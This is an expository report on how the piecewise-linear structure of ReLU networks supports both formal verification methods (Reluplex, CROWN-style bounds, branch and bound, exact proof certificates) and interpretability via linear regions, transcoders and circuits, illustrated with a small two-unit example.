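# Can the piecewise-linear structure of neural networks support both verification and guaranteed interpretations?

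## Linear regions, verification and interpretability

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It passes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, through a sequence of layers and returns another list, such as a score for each label the image might carry. One of the simplest components of these layers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which takes a number z and returns max(0, z), so negative numbers become zero and positive ones stay the same. A network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into flat-sided regions, and within each region the whole network, however deep, multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

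Formal verification and interpretability both use this fact. In formal verification, researchers prove statements about a network's behaviour on every input in some set, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried. In interpretability, researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing and explain it in terms a person can follow. A proof that a network never gives a certain bad answer may not explain why, and convincing explanations of a network's behaviour usually come without proof. The piecewise-linear structure is an obvious starting point for combining the two fields, because it describes the network exactly and in a form that software can analyse.

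### Patterns and regions

A ReLU layer takes a vector h from the previous layer and computes ReLU(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each entry of Wh + b corresponds to one unit, which is on for a given input if that entry is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which units in the network are on, and a linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern.

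It takes only a little algebra to see why the network is linear (strictly, affine, since there is a constant term) on each region. A unit that is on passes its number along, and a unit that is off outputs zero. For inputs with a known pattern, then, applying the ReLUs in a layer has the same effect as multiplying by a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With two hidden layers the network becomes

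$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

and since $D_1$ and $D_2$ stay the same throughout the region, we can multiply out:

$$f(x) = (W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1)\,x + (W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3).$$

That is one matrix and one vector. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any number of layers. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation more concretely, as setting to zero the rows of the weight matrices that belong to units that are off, then multiplying the resulting matrices together. The product is also the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so it is easy to compute at any single point.

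The same algebra determines the shape of a region. Once the on/off pattern is known, the number arriving at each unit is an affine function of x, so the condition that a unit is on or off is a linear inequality. A region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, so it is convex with flat sides. Some papers call it a polytope, including *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026).

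A network with two units is enough to show all of this. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

On paper there are four patterns:

| Pattern | What it requires | Where that happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | x₁ > x₂ | the triangle below the diagonal | x₁ − x₂ |
| 0, 1 | x₂ > x₁ | the triangle above the diagonal | x₂ − x₁ |
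| 0, 0 | x₁ = x₂ | the diagonal itself | 0 |
| 1, 1 | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₁ | nowhere | none |

So only two regions have any area, and across the whole square the network computes |x₁ − x₂|, the distance between its two inputs. In the last row, multiplying the matrices for the pattern 1, 1 gives the formula y = 0, but no input produces that pattern, and the formula would be wrong almost everywhere if one did. Sattelberg and colleagues found the same problem in a two-unit network for exclusive-or (a function that depends on whether its two inputs agree), where the fourth pattern would require the sum of the inputs to be both above 0 and below −1.

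Whether the diagonal counts as a region depends on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, no two of them equivalent. In one of their examples, a network with six hidden units, seven patterns occur, but only five cover any area, and the function has only three linear pieces. There are fewer pieces than patterns with area because neighbouring regions can have the same formula, for example when a whole layer is off (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*). In this report, a region always belongs to a pattern. Whether slivers without area, like the diagonal, count as regions makes little difference, because they lie on the edges of larger regions and, since the network is continuous,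 the neighbours' formulas give the right value there too.

### What verification asks

A verification problem consists of a network, an input set, and a specification, which formally states what the output must satisfy for every input in the set. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice of describing the unwanted outputs and checking whether any input in the set produces one. Such an input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If none exists, the specification holds, and a proof of that is a certificate.

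The standard specification is local robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the example of a classifier for handwritten digits, one image, and a number ε. Before a timeout, the verifier must either prove that no image within ε of the original gets a different label or produce one that does. There are infinitely many images within ε, so testing can find a failure but cannot prove that none exists.

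The specification "y is at most 1 on the unit square" can be checked for the two-unit network one linear region at a time. Below the diagonal, y equals x₁ − x₂, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the corner (1, 0). Above the diagonal, the same holds with the inputs swapped. These two small calculations verify the specification for every input in the square. In principle, the same approach works for any ReLU network and any specification made of linear inequalities, but the number of regions grows so fast with network size that practical verifiers must avoid checking most of them.

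Nearly all such proofs come with a caveat, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. In the 2026 competition, the organisers checked each claimed counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, and separately classified those that violated the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs this close to the specification's boundary, every verdict depends on the implementation.

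### What interpretability asks

The two-unit network computes what can be well described as "the distance between its inputs", but that description appears in neither the weights nor the table above. Someone has to recognize that the two formulas are halves of one familiar function. A verifier could certify the bound y ≤ 1 without anyone recognizing this.

Woods and colleagues distinguish the fields similarly. Verification aims to guarantee that a system will not produce an unsafe output, while explanation aims to uncover how the system decides and present that succinctly to a user. They argue that explanation stays useful even for a system proved safe, since users won't necessarily trust the system on an outside regulator's word.

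Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability most relevant here, tries to reverse-engineer networks into parts with understandable functions. Its central concept is the circuit, a part of a network that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph, whose nodes may be single units or larger components, depending on the level of detail wanted. To run a circuit alone, researchers must choose outputs for the rest of the network, and they usually fix these at constant values, a practice known as patching.

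The choice of constant matters even in the running example. If the circuit keeps only the first unit and sets the second to zero, it computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which matches the network below the diagonal and is off by as much as 1 above it. Setting the second unit to its average instead, which is 1/6 if the inputs are spread evenly over the square, reduces the worst error to 5/6 but introduces an error of 1/6 below the diagonal. Which circuit is better depends on the inputs one cares about.

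Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between words and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that process each position in the text separately. Individual MLP units tend to respond to many unrelated things, so a circuit made of them can be correct and still make no sense to a reader. Researchers usually address this by training a sparse, more readable substitute for part of the model, called a replacement network.

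A sparse autoencoder is a replacement network that takes a vector of the model's internal activations, rewrites it as a much longer list of features of which only a few are non-zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. A transcoder has the same form but a different target: from the input of an MLP it tries to reproduce the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

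$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ determines how strongly one feature responds to the input x, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is what that feature contributes to the output. Training minimises

$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1,$$

where z(x) is the vector of feature activations. The first term rewards imitation of the MLP, the second pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. For one feature in the small language model GPT-2, the word pieces that fed it most strongly included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to respond to Eastern European, mostly Polish, surnames.

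Transcoders support more general statements about how features connect than sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder leaves the original MLP in place between an earlier feature and a later one, so the connection between them changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues show that with transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a constant. The constant depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for all inputs. This result applies to the original model only to the extent that the transcoders match it.

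A transcoder of this form is also a ReLU network with its own activation patterns and linear regions, so a verifier can in principle work on it directly.

### Joining an explanation to a proof

Training makes a transcoder close to the MLP on average over the sampled text, but a proof must cover the worst case. The faithfulness gap, which we write as δ, is the largest difference between the model's computation and the explanation's over a whole input set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses this measure for replacement networks, requiring that no coordinate differ by more than δ anywhere in the set. Hadad and colleagues set a similar requirement for circuits.

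A bound on the gap between a network and its explanation lets a proof about the explanation carry over to the network. Let f be the network, X the input set, and E an explanation precise enough to compute with. Suppose that, for every x in X, E(x) is within δ of f(x) and the specification allows every output within δ of E(x). Then f meets the specification on X.

*Proof.* Take any x in X; by the first assumption, f(x) lies within δ of E(x).
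By the second, every output that close to E(x) is allowed, so f(x) is allowed. ∎

If the specification is that one label outscores the rest, the winner in E must lead by a margin of more than 2δ, because its score could drop by δ while a rival's rises by δ.

Verification researchers have used rules of this kind for years, mainly to save time. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges units that behave alike to get a smaller network, bounds the error this introduces, and transfers robustness proofs to the original network when the error is small enough. Elboher and colleagues prove separately that the smaller network satisfies the specification and that this is enough for the original to satisfy it too. Their smaller network returns a range guaranteed to contain the original's output, so the range already accounts for the error and no separate δ is needed. Neither method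 requires anyone to understand the smaller network, but a combined guarantee does.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) distinguishes proofs that encode a neural circuit directly for a solver from proofs that check an external symbolic explanation because the circuit is too hard to encode. The second kind also requires establishing that the explanation matches the circuit.

The rule is hard to dispute mathematically, but it can give weak results depending on what goes into it, and the running example shows most of the ways this can happen. Suppose the explanation is E(x) = x₁ − x₂, "how far the first input exceeds the second", and the input set contains only points where x₂ exceeds x₁ by at most 0.1. The gap δ is then 0.2. Since E never exceeds 1, the rule proves that y is at most 1.2, which is true but slightly weak. If the input set is widened to the whole square, δ rises to 2, because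 at the point (0, 1) the network outputs 1 and the explanation gives −1. The rule can then prove only that y is at most 3.

An input set can therefore be too small to be useful or too large for the explanation to hold throughout it. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that the sets they can handle are still too small to combine their layer-by-layer results into a statement about a whole language model. The main demonstration in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* covers a declared list of 1,280 prompts. The value δ must be a proved upper bound on the gap between model and explanation, because searching for inputs where they disagree gives only a lower bound.

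The specification can fail to capture what matters. Local robustness guarantees that the label stays the same near a given image, even if that label is wrong.

The rule does not test whether E is readable. If E is the constant 1/2, it stays within 1/2 of the network on the whole square and satisfies the specification y ≤ 1 with a margin of exactly 1/2, so the rule applies and gives the best possible bound. Yet "the output is about a half" omits the one thing worth knowing about this network, that it compares its inputs. Setting E equal to f gives δ = 0 but explains nothing. Readability has to be checked separately, so far mostly by human judgement. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Ladner and Althoff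 warn that even a readable and faithful replacement may be incomplete, because with too few features it may have none for the unsafe thing an auditor is looking for.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this work. Some hold that a linear region can serve as both explanation and proof. Others would have verifiers certify circuits and replacement networks. A third group does the reverse and uses an understanding of the network to shorten proofs about it. Sceptics think linear regions are the wrong unit of explanation. These groups disagree mainly about how far proofs can scale, what a partial guarantee is worth for safety, and how much of the approach carries over to models built with GELU and SwiGLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that are not piecewise linear.

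## How verifiers use linear regions

Suppose a verifier must prove that the two-unit network's output y never exceeds 1.5 on the unit square. The true maximum is 1, so a method can prove this even if its upper bound on y is somewhat loose. Let z = x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1. Then the first unit outputs v₁ = ReLU(z), the second outputs v₂ = ReLU(−z), and y = v₁ + v₂.

Verifiers can check the on/off cases exactly or compute bounds that hold for many cases at once, and the strongest tools do both.

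### Checking cases exactly

Finding the largest y in a single linear region is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. In the example, the maximum of y is 1 in each of the two regions. Linear programs use ≥ rather than >, so the other two patterns now contain the diagonal, where y is 0. All four maxima are below 1.5, which proves the specification.

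*Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a network with N units can have up to $2^N$ activation patterns. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Verification is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network, but a verifier can often avoid checking most of the patterns.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off deciding whether each unit is active or inactive for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly repairs values that break a constraint. Reluplex gives each unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function.

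Their worked example happens to use the same two units as ours, with a single input z between 0 and 1. The query is whether the output can be at least 0.5. All variables start at 0, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It raises the output to 0.5, as the query demands.
2. The output is the sum of v₁ and v₂, so it raises v₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit now outputs 0.5 on an input of 0, which no ReLU does, so it raises that unit's input to 0.5.
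4. The network's input z must follow to 0.5, and the second unit's input must fall to −0.5. The second unit's output is already 0, which is correct.

Every constraint now holds, and the algorithm has found its answer without first deciding whether any unit was on or off. If the same unit needs repeated repair (five times in the experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many units to split. In exact arithmetic, it is also sound (it never proves a false statement) and complete (it always settles the question given enough time).

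Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Splitting about 10% of the units often tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each remaining unit was active or inactive. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible combinations of active and inactive units in a single network. Marabou, a later verifier from the same line of research, also splits units only when it has to.

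Another exact method hands the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose we know that a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, sets out the standard encoding, in which v is the unit's output and d is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

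$$v \ge 0,\qquad v \ge z,\qquad v \le u\,d,\qquad v \le z - l(1-d),\qquad d\in\{0,1\}.$$

If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints force v = z. If d = 0, the first and third force v = 0. The encoding is exact, but even this method requires finding valid bounds l and u for the units beforehand.

General-purpose solvers can struggle with the resulting choices. On eight simple ACAS Xu queries, the commercial solver Gurobi finished three in about a second each and hit the four-hour time limit on the other five. Its logs showed that it had to split into cases only on the five that timed out. Reluplex solved all eight queries, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

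### Bounding many cases at once

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every possible value, which gives guaranteed limits on the output. The simplest such set is an interval. In the example, z and −z both lie in [−1, 1], so v₁ and v₂ both lie in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5. The interval calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, although one outputs 1 only when z = 1 and the other only when z = −1.

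A tighter method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. This only takes approximation for unstable units, which are on for some inputs in the input set and off for others. A unit that is always on or always off is already linear. For an unstable unit with input between l and u, the graph of ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u), and the smallest convex shape containing it is a triangle:

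$$v \ge 0,\qquad v \ge z,\qquad v \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l).$$

The last inequality is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives v₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 for the first unit and v₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2 for the second. Adding them,

$$y \;\le\; \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{1-z}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

The z terms cancel, and the specification holds with 0.5 to spare.

Gokavarapu proves that if d may take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer encoding allows exactly the values of z and v in the triangle. The main step is to eliminate d. The third constraint gives d ≥ v/u, and since l is negative, the fourth then gives v ≤ z − l + lv/u, which rearranges to the sloping top edge. Mixed-integer solvers usually start by ignoring the requirement that d be a whole number, so they start from the triangle relaxation.

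Relaxing every unit this way and solving one linear program gives good bounds, but it is slow for large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which avoids the linear program and encloses each unit between just two lines. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1.

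CROWN then works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, replacing each unit by its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is linear in that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the units one layer earlier, so the same step applies again. At the end there is one linear function, a·x + c, that lies above the network's output everywhere in the input set. If the set contains every x whose coordinates are each within ε of those of some x₀, the maximum of this function is

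$$a\cdot x_0 + c + \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|,$$

which takes almost no time to compute. To get l and u for a hidden unit, CROWN runs the same procedure with that unit as the output.

In the example, CROWN's upper bound is again 1. Its lower bound depends on the slopes. The lower lines are α₁z for the first unit and −α₂z for the second, so y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)z. Equal slopes give the best possible bound, y ≥ 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. Every choice between 0 and 1 is sound, so a program can search for good slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any point. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this method, which became known as α-CROWN. It can give tighter bounds than the linear program because it also adjusts the bounds on hidden units, which the linear program takes as fixed.

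Zonotopes are another common enclosure. They describe each unit by a slope, an offset and an error interval:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = s\,z + t + e,\qquad s=\frac{u}{u-l},\qquad t=\frac{-ul}{2(u-l)},\qquad |e|\le t.$$

Geometrically, this is a strip between two parallel lines, and the upper line is again the top of the triangle. In the example, v₁ = z/2 + 1/4 + e₁ and v₂ = −z/2 + 1/4 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are each at most 1/4 in size. When they are added, z cancels because both units share that symbol. The sum is 1/2 + e₁ + e₂, so y lies between 0 and 1. Each error keeps its own symbol so that later layers can cancel errors too.

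This form resembles the faithfulness gap δ. The expression sz + t is a simple approximation of the unit, and the bound on e limits how far the two can differ anywhere in the range. With a different slope, offset and error bound, the same form can enclose a smooth activation function.

None of these enclosures is always tight enough to prove a true property. Suppose we want to prove that v₁ − v₂ never exceeds z by more than 0.25. This is true because v₁ is the positive part of z and v₂ is the size of its negative part, so v₁ − v₂ always equals z. At z = 0, however, the triangle allows v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0, so the relaxation can prove only a limit of 0.5. Proving the limit of 0.25 requires a case split.

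### Joining bounds to case splits

Branch and bound starts by bounding the whole problem. If that bound doesn't prove the specification, the verifier picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each. It drops any case whose bound proves the specification and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

One split is enough for the last example. If the first unit is on, then z ≥ 0, the second unit must be off, and v₁ − v₂ = z − 0. If the first unit is off, the second must be on, and v₁ − v₂ = 0 − (−z). The difference is z in both cases. Splitting also gives a maximum of exactly 1 for the original output y.

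CROWN's plain bound propagation computes ranges over the original input set and cannot use a split condition such as z ≥ 0. In the first case above, it would still give −z an upper bound of 1, and so would not detect that the second unit is off. It can also fail to detect that several splits contradict each other. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with these bounds alone is therefore incomplete, and they used a linear programming solver when they needed to check whether a case was possible.

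Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for that solver. Their method adds a multiple of each split condition to the bound. In the case where z ≥ 0, the quantity βz is never negative for β ≥ 0, so adding it to −z can only raise the value:

$$-z \;\le\; -z + \beta z \;=\; (\beta - 1)z.$$

Setting β = 1 gives −z ≤ 0, which shows that the second unit is off. As with the slopes, every allowed β gives a valid bound, and the verifier can search for a good one by gradient ascent. If the splits contradict each other, the multipliers can tighten the bound without limit, and the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is sound and complete.

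The new method was compared with earlier verifiers on three image classifiers. On the Deep model, it took an average of 5.7 seconds and 41 branches per query. An earlier method that solved linear programs took 2,751 seconds and 401 branches, and ran out of time on 39% of the queries. On the Base model, the new method went through about 200 times as many branches as the older one but took about a twentieth of the time (118 seconds against 2,368). The timings for the older methods are those their own authors reported, so the exact ratios may partly reflect different hardware. Still, the new method was faster because it needed fewer branches on some networks and processed each branch much faster, running many at once on a GPU.

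These methods form the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it now also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that remove impossible combinations from the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can switch to a mixed-integer encoding and use α-CROWN to compute the bounds l and u that the encoding needs.

### Where the speed comes from

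Piecewise linearity makes this search exact. Each ReLU has only two cases, so the branching must end. Once no unstable units remain, each case is a linear program with no approximation. If such a case contains no counterexample, there is a proof of this that others can check using only rational arithmetic.

Most of the speed comes from enclosing each activation function between a line above and a line below, which works for many kinds of function. Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN for networks with tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations as well as ReLU. It could bound a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, without examining any linear regions. The current α,β-CROWN can bound transformers and branch on activations other than ReLU. ReLU still has one advantage, because a stable ReLU adds no approximation error, while a smooth activation adds some over any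 interval where it curves.

This limits what a fast proof can contribute to an explanation. The argument that y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1 covers both regions of the example at once, without distinguishing between them. Verifiers become faster largely by examining fewer regions, so as they improve, they provide less information about what the network does in each one. Anyone who wants that information must work it out separately.

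### Certificates in exact arithmetic

The exact structure is most useful when someone doubts the verifier. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but an answer that none exists is harder to check because it may depend on millions of rounded calculations in a large, heavily optimised program. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions were too slow. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error and reset their equations when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that even complete verifiers have bugs and numerical errors that an attacker could exploit, and judges it nearly infeasible to verify a mature verifier's own code.

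The alternative is to have the verifier write down a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear inequalities, a classical result called Farkas' lemma says what such a proof looks like. If a set of inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Suppose the example did have a point with y ≥ 1.5. Together with the triangle relaxation, this would require

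$$v_1 - \tfrac12 z \le \tfrac12,\qquad v_2 + \tfrac12 z \le \tfrac12,\qquad -v_1 - v_2 \le -\tfrac32.$$

Multiplying each of the three inequalities by 1 and adding them cancels everything on the left, leaving the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/2. The multipliers (1, 1, 1) are the certificate for this step, and a reader can check them without trusting the program that found them.

A full proof must also justify the inequalities themselves, including the bounds l and u. Gokavarapu uses the same idea here. For instance, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 certifies that z ≤ 1. He shows that every true linear consequence of a solvable set of linear inequalities has a certificate of this kind. If a set with n variables has no solution, there is always a certificate of this that uses at most n + 1 of the inequalities, so certificates can stay short even when the verifier has generated many constraints. *Incremental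 Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that the computation needed to check a certificate grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

When the verifier splits the problem into cases, its proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes Marabou's proof format, in which each leaf has a list of multipliers showing that its case is impossible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original proof checker was written in C++ and itself used floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a checker and formally proved it correct, but it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it only works on small networks.

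In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) tried to make checkable proofs more practical. Their verifier combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program for problems made of true/false choices, and writes proofs in a standard format that an independent checker reads with exact arithmetic. They tested it on networks with between 64 and 1,024 units, and over 99% of the proofs passed. In one failure, the verifier wrongly reported that a property held when Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof had a gap at the cases where the error could have occurred, so a user would have known where to look. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing of the network, so a mistake there could go unnoticed.

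This reliability makes verification slower. On 180 ACAS Xu queries, PICID running on 16 cores proved 110 properties, and 98 of the proofs passed the check in full. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, proved 135, but only 58 had proofs that passed. For most of the other 77, NeuralSAT produced no proof or the checker ran out of time or memory. NeuralSAT's checker also relies on floating-point arithmetic. Isac and colleagues say PICID is slower than leading verifiers because it omits symbolic bounding methods, whose results are hard to turn into detailed proofs.

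So the methods that make verifiers fast are also the ones that current proof systems handle worst. I see no barrier in principle for ReLU networks,

 since the lines that CROWN draws around a ReLU are themselves linear inequalities with exact certificates, as in the three-line proof above. The practical difficulty is recording and checking so many of them. Isac and colleagues list this as future work, along with proofs for activations that are not piecewise linear.

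### Reusing impossible cases

The on/off cases also let a verifier reuse results from one problem in the next. If it finds that some combination of units being on and off cannot lead to a counterexample, it can record that combination, called a conflict, and skip every later case that contains it. PICID gets its conflicts from the proofs. The multipliers show which split decisions the contradiction used, and dropping the others lets the conflict rule out more cases. On properties that both could prove, PICID without parallel processing was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou writing proofs in the same format.

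In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse conflicts from earlier queries in later queries about the same network. This is sound when the later query narrows the input set or the set of unwanted outputs, because a combination that was impossible before stays impossible under stricter conditions. In the running example, no input in the unit square turns both units strictly off, so a verifier that has recorded this need not check it again for any smaller square inside.

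They added the technique to Marabou and tried it on three tasks. The first was finding how far a digit image can be perturbed before its label changes, which takes a series of queries at different distances. Average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The second task involved 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, all of which had required splitting the input set into smaller pieces. Average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. These speedups are useful but much smaller than those from replacing linear programs with CROWN-style bounds.

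The third task was to explain the network's label for an image of a traffic sign. The verifier looks for a set of pixels that guarantees the label whatever the other pixels are, and that loses this guarantee if any pixel is removed. Reusing conflicts found smaller sets sooner, but the final sets were almost the same size, averaging 844 pixels with reuse and 849 without. This comparison covers only the 70 images out of 1,000 where there were conflicts to reuse. Each set comes with a proof that its pixels guarantee the label, but the proof doesn't show how the network uses them.

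## The view that linear regions can be both explanation and proof

Inside a single linear region, anyone can read from the network's formula how much each input contributes to each score. The formula is exact, so the faithfulness gap δ is zero, and the region's inequalities define precisely where it applies. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs and five scores, so in any one region it reduces to five linear formulas containing 30 numbers in all, which an engineer could check by hand.

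Within a single linear region, an exact copy of the network is far smaller than the network itself. This answers the objection from the first section that an explanation identical to the network explains nothing. The case for this view depends on how many inputs each copy covers and whether people can understand it.

### Exact formulas for single regions

The approach goes back to OpenBox, a method from *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) that rewrites a network as a set of linear classifiers, one for each region. OpenBox explains a prediction with two sets of coefficients. Those in the region's formula show which input features raise or lower each score, and those in the region's inequalities show why the input belongs to that region.

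They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the network's responses. On images of clothing, LIME's fitted models often disagreed with the network, while OpenBox reproduced every prediction, as the algebra guarantees. Zeroing the pixels OpenBox ranked highest also changed the network's predictions more, on average, than zeroing LIME's. For about half the images, OpenBox gave exactly the same explanation for an image and its nearest neighbour because both lay in one region, but identical explanations weren't guaranteed for the rest.

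The networks in the image tests had only ten hidden units. One of them, trained to tell coats from pullovers, used 23 of its 1,024 possible patterns on the training images. OpenBox lists only the regions that contain training data, and adds a region whenever a new input falls outside those already listed. The list therefore matches the network on the regions found so far, but can't support claims about the others.

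Chu and colleagues found the formulas of ordinary networks cluttered. They got readable ones by training networks with sparse, non-negative weights. These formulas highlighted the collar of a coat or the shoulder of a pullover, and test accuracy on coats and pullovers barely fell, from 86.8% to 86.7%. But over 98% of the training images then fell into one region, so the network with the clearest explanations was, for most purposes, a single linear classifier.

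In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) computed the same formulas for individual inputs and counted regions as networks got deeper. One of their datasets has 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers and labelled as spam or not. The roughly 3,680 training emails fell into 195 regions in a network with one hidden layer of eight units, and into 1,981 regions in a network with three layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. The deeper network had fewer than two training emails per region on average, so an exact explanation of one of its regions explains little more than a single email. The test emails fell into 507 of the deeper network's regions, and 235 of those had contained no training email.

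Small regions also limit how far the formulas can predict the effect of changing an input, because a formula is exact only until the change crosses a boundary. Barua and colleagues estimated the distance to the nearest boundary for flowers in a standard dataset, with each measurement scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The median was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. These estimates don't guarantee that smaller changes stay within the region, because the calculation divides each unit's input by the size of that unit's own weights. For later layers, this gives a distance in the previous layer's outputs, not in the flower measurements. Using the unit's coefficients on the original inputs, which the region's formula supplies, would fix this.

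### Answering "why" and "why not"

Woods and colleagues use linear regions to explain why a network gave a particular output and why it didn't give another, since a formula for the scores doesn't by itself give a reason for the decision.

Suppose we use the two units of the running example to choose among three labels. The score for "first is much larger" is v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the score for "second is much larger" is v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the score for "close" is always 1/2. The network outputs the label with the highest score. At the input (0.9, 0.2), v₁ is 0.7 and v₂ is 0, so the label is "first is much larger".

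The "why" algorithm runs the network once, records the activation pattern, and writes down the region's inequalities. It then adds the inequalities that make the winning label beat each rival. Here that gives

$$x_1 - x_2 > 0,\qquad x_2 - x_1 \le 0,\qquad x_1 - x_2 > \tfrac12,\qquad x_1 - x_2 > 0.$$

The first two inequalities come from the units and the last two from the labels. Most are redundant, and the algorithm removes them with linear programs. For each inequality, it finds the largest violation that the remaining inequalities allow, and drops the inequality if they allow none. Only x₁ − x₂ > 1/2 is left.

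This is a good explanation and also a certificate, because every point in the square that satisfies the inequality gets the same label. At (0.9, 0.2) the difference exceeds 1/2 by 0.2, so both inputs can change by any amount less than 0.1 without changing the label. For a region of this kind, local robustness follows from the explanation without further search.

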